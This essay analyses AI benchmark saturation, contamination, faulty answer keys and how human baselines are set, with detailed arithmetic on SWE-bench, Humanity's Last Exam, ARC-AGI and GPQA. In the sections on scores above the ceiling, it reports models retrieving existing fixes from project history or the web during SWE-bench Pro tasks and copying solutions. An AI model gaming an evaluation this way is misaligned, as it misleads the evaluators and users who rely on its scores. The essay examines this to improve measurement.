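To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks in total. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring, a usable leaderboard and appearances in at least five reports. They then added others from widely cited papers and from searches for types that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, including age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the items.

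The index was "high" or "very high" for 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%), including 14 rated "very high". The paper describes this as widespread saturation, but by its own definition some of the 29 have only stagnated. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whether it scored 99% or 11%. LiveBench, which the paper describes as stagnated at 79%, has an index of 0.99, higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500, where the best score is 99.2%.

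For the same gap and number of items, the formula even gives a slightly higher index to stagnation, where scores bunch in the middle of the scale, than to scores that bunch near the top, because the term s(1 − s) is largest at 50%.

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that tight clustering at a low level does not mean a task is solved, and that reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rarely available. They also wanted a measure that did not depend on hand-picked ceilings, and given that aim, the index is a reasonable measure of how closely the best models cluster. The figure of 29 should likewise be read as a measure of clustering, and it too depends on α. With α = 1, every item counts, which can only lower an index, so the total would have been smaller.

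#### Age and size

Older benchmarks were more often saturated, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share with a "high" or "very high" index was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. If each group contained about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of this 12-point difference would be about 16 points.

The paper nevertheless names age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Age had a more reliable effect in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant, than in the simple comparison. The paper notes that the study does not identify a cause. After accounting for age, neither the number of citations a benchmark had received nor the number of developer reports that used it had a significant association with saturation.

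The study may also have missed part of the age trend because it excluded benchmarks without a sufficiently current leaderboard, including BIG-Bench. If people stop updating a leaderboard once all the good models score alike on it, this rule will have left out some of the oldest and most saturated tests. The evidence makes an effect of age plausible but doesn't establish it.

The other main predictor was size, with larger benchmarks having lower indices. This is partly built into the formula, because n appears in the standard error. If the same five SimpleBench scores had come from a test 16 times as large, the index would have been 0.61 instead of 0.89, and the label "moderate" instead of "high". This is also a problem for the regression, which uses test size to predict an index calculated from test size. The resulting advice, to write more items so that smaller differences show, is sound,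 but it follows from the arithmetic of standard errors and doesn't depend on the survey.

#### Secret questions, answer formats and expert authors

Many benchmark makers keep their questions private to avoid contamination. Akhtar and colleagues tested whether public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation between them. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets first among myths about what prevents saturation.

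Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few for that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, about the same share as in the whole set, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Privacy could greatly raise or lower the saturation rate, and this study would be unlikely to detect it. The study's more cautious advice, that benchmark makers should not rely on privacy alone, is reasonable, but comparing 56 benchmarks with four adds little support for it.

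The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that offer fixed options, such as multiple choice, and 31 that require free answers. The two groups were of similar age, and the study found no meaningful difference in saturation between them. With groups of this size, the standard error of a difference in the share saturated is about 13 points, so a very large benefit from free answers is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 points.

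Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, and the paper attributes most of the difference to age. It also found no significant difference in saturation between benchmarks that fill in a fixed template, such as "What is the capital of ...?", and benchmarks whose questions vary freely.

Having experts write or select the items is the only design choice that the authors credit with some protection against saturation. Benchmarks made by experts had lower saturation indices than others of comparable age, while those made by crowdworkers, who are paid small sums for each online task, were more often saturated. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, which the authors accept may explain part of the difference.

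They also named ARC-AGI as a main example of an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated after long exposure, but this no longer holds. ARC-AGI-1 now has ten entries tied at 98.5%, which gives it an index of exactly 1, whatever the value of α. On ARC-AGI-2, the five highest scores by 20 November 2026 were between 93.8% and 95.8%. Expert authors may have delayed saturation on these tests but did not prevent it.

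### When saturation is good news

A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking the best models, but Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not a fault in itself. If a benchmark is valid, meaning that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them, then scores near its ceiling suggest that the top models have mastered the task. Someone who wants a model for that task can then choose by price or speed, because any of the top models will do.

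The five best models each failed between four and nine of the 500 problems in MATH-500. However, researchers have noted contamination in the benchmark, and the scores alone do not show how many of the correct answers a model worked out for itself.

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, including contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous questions. These 40 were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also almost two years older on average. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about models' abilities has been settled. Low scores on a hard benchmark at least make it obvious that there is more to find out.

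The paper recommends that benchmark makers publish confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, report results for each skill separately, and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. Separate results matter because two models can have the same total but different weaknesses. If a benchmark had equal numbers of spatial and social questions, a model with 95% on the spatial ones and 75% on the social ones would get the same 85% overall as a model with the reverse, although the choice between them could matter a great deal to a user.

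People may still run a benchmark after it is retired, because saturation concerns only the top models and the test may still separate the rest. In October 2026, the leading models had long been tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%.

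## Why scores climb towards the top of a benchmark

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public programming tasks. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Models very likely became better programmers in that time, but some of them also looked up the answers, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A score can rise for several reasons at once, and each has to be checked in a different way.

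### Better models, longer reasoning and new harnesses

A model trained on more or better data may solve problems that its predecessor could not. If the gain in ability is real, it should also appear on newly written items, in other formats and with another team's harness.

Models can also score higher by reasoning for longer, which gives them more chances to check a step or drop a bad approach. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, report this in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). However, they sorted finished answers by length and did not set the length themselves. Models tend to write most about the questions they find hardest, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the fall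 beyond 16,000 tokens. A better test would give the same model the same questions with different token limits.

Systems in public comparisons often differ in several ways at once. In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the previous leaders, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, scored roughly 9% (Fortune, 2025). The agent ran on a newer model, o3, could search the web, and spent five to thirty minutes on a piece of research. We can't determine from these scores alone how much of the 17-point gain came from the model, the tools or the time.

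The effect of a harness is easier to isolate, because an evaluator can run an old model again with new software. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified and raised the token limits. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the same models then scored significantly higher. Epoch AI re-tested the key models, and its chart now leaves out the older results by default. A chart that mixed old and new results would have shown a jump in February 2026 that did not come from better models.

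*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, charts progress since GPT-4o using the Center's own runs. The Center says it checked its set-up by reproducing the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Using one harness for every model removes most of the distortion that harnesses add to comparisons between models, but not all of it. A harness built around the tools of 2026 may hold back a model from 2024 whose developer never trained it to use them.

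### Contamination

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Somebody reports a bug in a public project, and somebody else fixes it and adds tests that confirm the fix. The benchmark gives a model the report and the code from before the fix, then runs those tests on the model's solution. The model is not shown the tests, but the report and the fix may have been on the web for years. Many developers train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the fix during training.

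OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company looked for signs that models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so for the most serious cases another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from only a fragment of another bug report. OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training.

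That is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. A better clue to its effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, involving the website-building toolkit Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1.

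If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks only because of memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score on the 500 tasks. The true figure could be lower, since an experienced Django programmer might have remembered the parameter too. It could also be higher, because memory may have helped with ordinary tasks that the model would otherwise sometimes have failed.

An evaluator can measure how much contamination raises a score by writing new items of the same kind and comparing scores on the two sets. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions held back for this purpose. However, the new items may be harder. Suppose a model scores 85% on the old items and 75% on the new ones, while an older model, whose training ended before either set was published, scores 50% and 46%. The new items therefore seem to be about four points harder, which leaves six points of the newer model's drop for contamination.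 This estimate combines four scores, each with its own error. With 200 items in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, its standard error is also about six points. Reducing that to two points would take about 2,000 items in each set.

### Training for the format

A developer who wants a good score on SWE-bench can turn thousands of other bug reports into practice tasks, without using any from the benchmark itself. A model trained on them will learn some programming, but it may also learn habits that help only on this kind of benchmark, such as making the smallest change that lets the tests pass. Fresh items in the same format won't expose those habits, because they work there too. To detect them, an evaluator would have to test the same skill in a different format.

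METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes something close to this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid four maintainers to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four would have rejected many of the solutions. They worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 tasks.

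Passing the tests is evidently easier than satisfying a maintainer. This does not prove that developers trained their models for the tests, since a model without such training could also write working code that a maintainer dislikes. Outsiders can rarely see which practice tasks a developer used, so the size of the effect of such training is largely unknown.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

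Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote them for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before sending a question to human reviewers, the organisers tried it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question got through only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this check. Reviewers narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the final questions.

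Adversarial selection means choosing questions because current models fail them, which in itself lowers the first scores. In an invented example, contributors submit 1,000 questions. Model A answers 600 of them correctly nine times out of ten and never gets the other 400 right. The organisers ask it each question once and keep the ones it misses, which are the 400 it always fails and 60 of the others. When they run the model again on these 460 questions, it gets about 54 of the 60 right and scores only 12%.

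Model B also has the knowledge to answer 600 of the original 1,000 questions, made up of 480 of A's 600 and 120 of the other 400. Of the remaining 460 questions, it has the knowledge to answer 168, and it answers about 151 of them correctly.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 460 that model A missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54% | 12% |
| Model B | 54% | 33% |

If B came out a year after A, a chart would show the score almost tripling, although the two models are equally able.

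The first scores on the real exam were low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. The makers write that this is "partially by design", and that models get some questions right because their answers vary from run to run. They also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. When deep research reached 26.6%, Fortune suggested that AI might be "more than a quarter of the way to surpassing the boundaries of human knowledge". But the low end of the scale reflects which questions a few models failed in 2024, and has little to do with where human knowledge begins or ends.

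Adversarial selection probably explains only part of the later rise. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and scored 7.8%, about the same as o1, so a newer model doesn't automatically gain as model B did. The organisers filtered questions using several models, and models from different companies probably share many gaps because they learn from much the same web.

A modest improvement in the models may still have raised the score a lot, because many of the questions may have been only slightly too hard for the earlier models. Contributors only had to make a question hard enough to stump those models, and the organisers encouraged them to rework a question when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

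Later in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Progress was a little slower than the exam's makers had thought plausible, which was that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 5.5 led in September 2026 with 61.4% on the text-only questions, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. These scores come from different harnesses, and some include the questions with images, so the differences between them are approximate.

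### How faulty items set the ceiling

A model gets no credit for the right answer if the answer key is wrong. One question on Humanity's Last Exam concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to give the expected acceptance rate when the two are the same model. In theory, the rate is exactly 1, but the key gave a rate below 1 on the grounds that hardware introduces small rounding differences.

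Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. One question about metal fatigue could not be answered without assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that one million is equally standard. The same study closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with a wrong or physically impossible reference answer.

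Adversarial selection makes this problem worse. Suppose that 5% of submissions have a wrong answer key. A model will almost never give the particular wrong answer in the key, so nearly all of these questions will pass the filter. If about 186 of every 1,000 submissions pass, as with the attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, about 50 of those 186 have a wrong key. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 27%, and the human reviewers have to find them.

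Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation of the answer, which does not affect scoring. In their tests, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% before the revision to 43.3% after it. On the questions whose wording or key they had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If those questions account for the whole overall gain, about 26% of the text-only questions had a faulty wording or key.

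All seven models in the comparison scored higher on the corrected questions than on the revised test as a whole. This could happen if the filter had classed easy questions as hard because their answer keys were wrong. But the team also used models to look for faults and suggest repairs, so the new keys may be biased towards the answers that models give, although experts made the final decisions.

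If about a quarter of the questions are faulty, a perfect model would be marked wrong on most of them, and the highest achievable score on the original exam is probably around 80%. It would be lower if many of the 689 uncertain questions are also faulty. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% would then be much closer to the maximum than it looks, and the roughly 90% that Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields would be above it.

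### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of tests that reject correct work. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI had kept 500. The 138 tasks that OpenAI audited in 2026 were those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. The 59.4% with serious faults divide as follows:

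- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. In one task, they looked for a function called "get_annotation". A solution that worked perfectly but used another name for the function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

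The figure of 59.4% probably overstates the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks after o3 often failed them, and a model will often fail a task that has faulty tests. If all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500 are faulty, or 16.4%. The tests for the other tasks are less likely to reject correct work, because o3 solved those tasks consistently. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which it described as "relatively low".

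The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. With a ceiling of about 84%, the best score could rise by only about three more points.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. This time it started from all 731 tasks, and an automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low.

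A developer has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, so an outside check is useful. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient, and a model can solve those.

On 8 October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had launched Benchmark Reviews, a systematic audit meant to be a consistent source of information on the quality of benchmarks. A review can rate a benchmark as verified or flawed, or conclude that there is not enough information. SWE-bench Verified is now rated "Flawed". Epoch AI also makes benchmarks, so some of the tests it reviews will compete with its own. It has been willing to correct its own tests, though, and fixed errors in 42%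 of the problems in its mathematics test FrontierMath, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, but experts can use statistics to choose which questions to check. If strong models fail a question that weaker ones get right, for example, the answer key may be wrong. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that uses such patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

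### Scores above the ceiling

The best pass rate OpenAI reports on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, which is higher than the 70% ceiling that would apply if about 30% of the tasks were broken and none of those could be passed. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution can pass, so these tasks do not lower the ceiling. The table removes the tasks for which this was the main fault and recalculates the ceiling from each of OpenAI's two reviews.

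| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Tests mainly too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks that obstruct correct work | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if no model can pass those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Such tasks passed by a model with 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |

A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 26 tasks that were supposed to be nearly impossible to solve properly. The reviewers may have been too strict. If a description doesn't mention the name of a function, a model might still guess it, as might a programmer who knows the project's conventions. The model may also have memorized the original solution during training or found it during the test.

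Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and its own models, investigated the last of these. According to the website Hyrax (2026), Cursor's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's stored history or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When they closed off the history and restricted internet access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model had a similar drop. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions in this way.

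The size of the drop shows that Opus 4.8 did not need most of the fixes it looked up. Tasks with a retrieved fix accounted for about 55 points of its 87.1%, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. If it still solved everything it had worked out for itself, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. Some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as documentation, which programmers also read on the web.

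With retrieval restricted, the model scored 73.0%, which is below both ceilings in the table but about 50 points above the best models' starting score of 23.3%. Looking up answers during the test does not explain that 50-point rise, although Cursor's experiment could not remove anything the model had memorised in training.

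## Which people the human baseline describes

A benchmark's human baseline can differ by dozens of points depending on who took the test. MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, has two human baselines that are 55 points apart. A model had already beaten the lower one when the benchmark came out in 2020, but models took a little over three more years to pass the higher one.

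### Crowdworkers, specialists and an expert nobody tested

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported that people without specialist knowledge, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%.

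Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the higher figure, 89.8%, for experts without testing a group of them. Many of the questions came from real exams, so they used the accuracy of a 95th-percentile candidate on those exams, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess".

MMLU's human expert baseline describes a team of specialists who each answer the questions in their own subject. To match it alone, one person would have to be a top exam candidate in medicine, law and 55 other subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that leading models now score over 90% on MMLU, which shows a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. But that score is an average over 57 subjects and can hide weak ones, so it doesn't show that a model beats the specialists in every subject. In 2020, GPT-3's scores ranged from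 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

The makers of GPQA did test experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises their results on the full set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field got 65% right, or 74% without the questions they identified as flawed in hindsight. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour on average. Their score is almost the same as the crowdworkers' on MMLU, but they were a very different group answering much harder questions.

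Stanford HAI gives an expert baseline of 81.2% for GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's 198 hardest questions. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to exceed that baseline, scoring 87.7% in late 2024, and the best score reached 93% in 2025. GPT-4 was already ahead of the skilled outsiders when the benchmark came out, scoring 39% on Diamond against their 34% on the easier full set.

The way the makers chose the Diamond questions may inflate the experts' scores. According to *Sanity Checks*, they kept only questions that both expert validators had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had got wrong. If every expert had a 65% chance on every question, the two validators would score 100% on the questions kept, but a third expert would still score 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the third expert would score higher than 65%, though still lower than the validators.

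Under this rule, the validators' score on Diamond would be 100%, not 81.2%. Either the makers applied the rule less strictly or the 81.2% comes from other answers. If the 81.2% comes from the people whose answers decided which questions were selected, a new group of experts would probably score lower.

### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large human test. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in 515 sessions, most of them in San Diego. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for every puzzle solved.

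A puzzle could enter the benchmark's evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. About a third of the puzzles tested had more than one test grid, and for those, solving one of the grids was enough. The 100% on the leaderboard means that every remaining puzzle met this condition, which was guaranteed because the makers had removed the puzzles that failed.

The 100% human baseline is useful as a statement about the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the next test in the series, says the human testing was meant to ensure that people could solve every task. On a leaderboard, however, 100% looks like a score that somebody achieved. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says its author knows of no one who has solved all 120 puzzles in the semi-private set, which is used for the models' leaderboard scores.

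Ordinary performance is enough to meet the condition that at least two people solve each puzzle. If nine people try each puzzle and each has a 53% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed on about 99% of the puzzles. Even a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of nine people and entering the benchmark.

Chollet and colleagues designed the newer test to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, but a reader might conclude that people find it slightly easier, because the leaderboard gives 100% for the newer test and one person scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The LessWrong post cites a study in which 1,729 crowdworkers averaged 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When ten workers tried each of those puzzles, at least one succeeded on 99% of them. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore mean 64%, 98% or 99%.

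### The average person on ARC-AGI-2

The post estimates the average test-taker's score at about 53% by dividing the average number of people who solved each puzzle by the number who tried it. The first number, about 4.8 for the semi-private set, was read from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper. ARC Prize's launch announcement says that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and dividing by ten gives 48%, which is why the post says "53% or lower".

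This estimate is weak because the number of people who tried each puzzle is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues give a range of two to ten. They also report 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid. If the semi-private puzzles had the same average, the human score would be 4.8/7.3, or 66%. The post also quotes a figure of 60% from ARC Prize's website, which would correspond to eight attempts per puzzle. The post's author could not tell which puzzles that figure covers.

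The table lists the published human figures and when models passed them. The dates come from Stanford HAI's list of ARC-AGI-2 scores as of February 2026 and from the later leaderboard scores.

| Human figure | What it measures | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 53% or lower | Average on the semi-private set, as estimated in the LessWrong post | Between November 2025 and February 2026 |
| 60% | ARC Prize's figure for the average test-taker | By February 2026 |
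| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded, including on puzzles later dropped | By February 2026 |
| 66% | Share of attempted test grids solved, reported after the selection of puzzles | By February 2026 |
| 75% | Share of attempts that succeeded, grouped by puzzle | February 2026 |
| 100% | Share of puzzles solved, at least in part, by two or more people | Not by 20 November 2026 |

The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%. A system built on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, scored 54.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without added refinement and 72.9% with it. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, above every average in the table.

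Models improved so fast that the choice of average changes the date they passed people by only about three months. Using the leaderboard's 100% as the human baseline instead matters far more, because models have passed the averages but not 100%.

All the averages have biases, some upward and some downward. The makers counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. As the LessWrong post points out, people with a fixed 90 minutes and $5 per solution had a reason to skip hard puzzles, so with more time they might have solved some of the puzzles recorded as failures. But the makers kept puzzles because people had solved them, which raises any average calculated from the same attempts.

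The participants came from many professions, and Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, technical experience or any other background factor they recorded. A different mix of professions might therefore have produced a similar average. But people who volunteer for a 90-minute puzzle session in San Diego are not a random sample of adults, and the study has no data on how people who didn't volunteer would have done.

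### Whether ambiguous puzzles hold scores down

An average near 53% could mean that the puzzles are hard or that many of them have several reasonable answers. The post's author thought difficulty was the more likely explanation. If every puzzle had two equally good answers and the key accepted only one, a perfect solver giving one answer would average 50%, so the benchmark would be saturated at about the human average. The author also noted that ARC Prize's launch post describes some ambiguity as deliberate.

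Later scores can test whether ambiguous puzzles explain the 53% score. If a is the share of puzzles with two equally good answers, a perfect solver that gives one answer per puzzle has an expected score of 1 − a/2, because it gets half of the ambiguous puzzles right and all the others. That score would be 53% only if 94% of the puzzles were ambiguous. But GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, which implies that at most 15% are ambiguous. The best score by 20 November was 95.8%, which lowers the limit to about 8%, or ten of the 120 puzzles. With two tries per puzzle, a solver could submit both answers, so this kind of ambiguity would not lower its score.

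More puzzles could be ambiguous than this calculation allows if a model has learned from the public puzzles which answers the makers tend to prefer. But if a model can predict that preference almost every time, ambiguity still doesn't limit scores to around 53%. Most of the human failures must therefore have other causes, such as difficulty, lack of time or lack of effort.

After Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, the author predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. The record is 95.8%, or 115 of 120 puzzles, one puzzle above the predicted limit.

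### The 90% on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam with scores for eight models and none for people. News reports have nevertheless compared models with experts who supposedly score about 90%. Live Science, for example, gave that figure without a source.

The exam's own audits suggest that 90% is too high. Phan and colleagues asked experts at leading US research universities to check 200 questions and let the question writers respond to any disagreement. They then removed or revised questions with similar problems and had another 200 checked. They estimate that experts still disagree with 15.4% of the public questions, so an expert who shared these reviewers' judgments would agree with the key on about 85%. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, which puts a disagreement rate of 10% about two standard errors below the estimate. Corrections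 by Zhai and colleagues suggest that about a quarter of the text-only questions had faulty wording or a faulty key, which makes a score of 90% even less plausible.

The review process also does not show that a second expert could solve each question. Reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues add that some answers rest on the contributor's own experiments, which are hard for an outsider to check.

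*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who attempted questions from the exam with a language model's help to novices who attempted them without it. The results can show how much the model helped, but not how well experts would do. Labeling a 90% line on a chart "human experts" would give the figure more authority than its known basis supports.

### One line for every kind of baseline

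Stanford HAI's chart shows every score as a percentage of the human baseline, but the kind of baseline varies between tests. For GPQA Diamond, it is the expert validators' score of 81.2%. For MMMU, a test of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, it is presumably the 88.6% that Stanford HAI gives for the best human expert. The best model scores were 93.0% on GPQA Diamond and 88.2% on MMMU, or 115% and just under 100% of the respective baselines. Part of this gap comes from comparing models with experts in general on one test and with the best expert on the other, so the gap alone doesn't show that models are further ahead in science than in interpreting diagrams.

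Other baselines would change the GPQA line substantially. A score of 93% would appear as 143% if the baseline were the 65% that experts scored on the full set, and as 274% if it were the 34% that skilled outsiders scored. The baseline also limits how high a line can go. A perfect score would appear as 123% on GPQA Diamond but only 113% on MMMU.

A ratio of correct answers can also make a large difference look small. On GPQA Diamond, the model gets 7% of questions wrong and the experts get 18.8% wrong. The experts make 2.7 times as many errors, but the chart shows the model only 15% ahead.

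Scores expressed as a percentage of a human baseline are easy to mistake for the share of tasks solved. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. OpenAI's audit put the best score at 80.9% in early 2026, so Stanford's figure is probably a percentage of the human baseline.

The gap between average and excellent people can be wide. In a creativity study with 100,000 participants, models scored above the average person but below the average of the more creative half. If the scores followed a bell curve, that half would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, at the 79th percentile. A model between the two averages would then score higher than at least half of people and lower than at least a fifth. A chart that sets the overall average at 100% would show this model only as better than human.

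### How SuperGLUE and SQuAD measured people

The chart also includes SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0, two older tests of language understanding. When *SuperGLUE* came out in 2019, the models tested on it trailed people by nearly 20 points. Within about a year, the best models had essentially caught up, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. By early 2023, people ranked eighth on the leaderboard.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores were obtained. The models had answered the full test sets, while people had often answered only a small sample. The methods of combining people's answers also varied by task. The table shows four of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, with the best score among the five leading models at the time.

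| Task | What people answered | How their answers became a score | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100 items | Majority vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 500 items | Majority vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | All 166 items | Majority vote of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
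| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | Four sets of 100 items | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them will be right 94% of the time. The people who scored 93.6% on RTE by majority vote may therefore have been no more accurate individually than those who scored 80.0% on WiC. WiC's human baseline could have been well above 80% if it had also used votes, though people tend to get the same items wrong, which reduces the benefit of voting.

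Small samples also make the human baseline imprecise. The human score of 89.0% on BoolQ, measured on 100 items, has a standard error of 3.1 points. The best model's lead of 3.4 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

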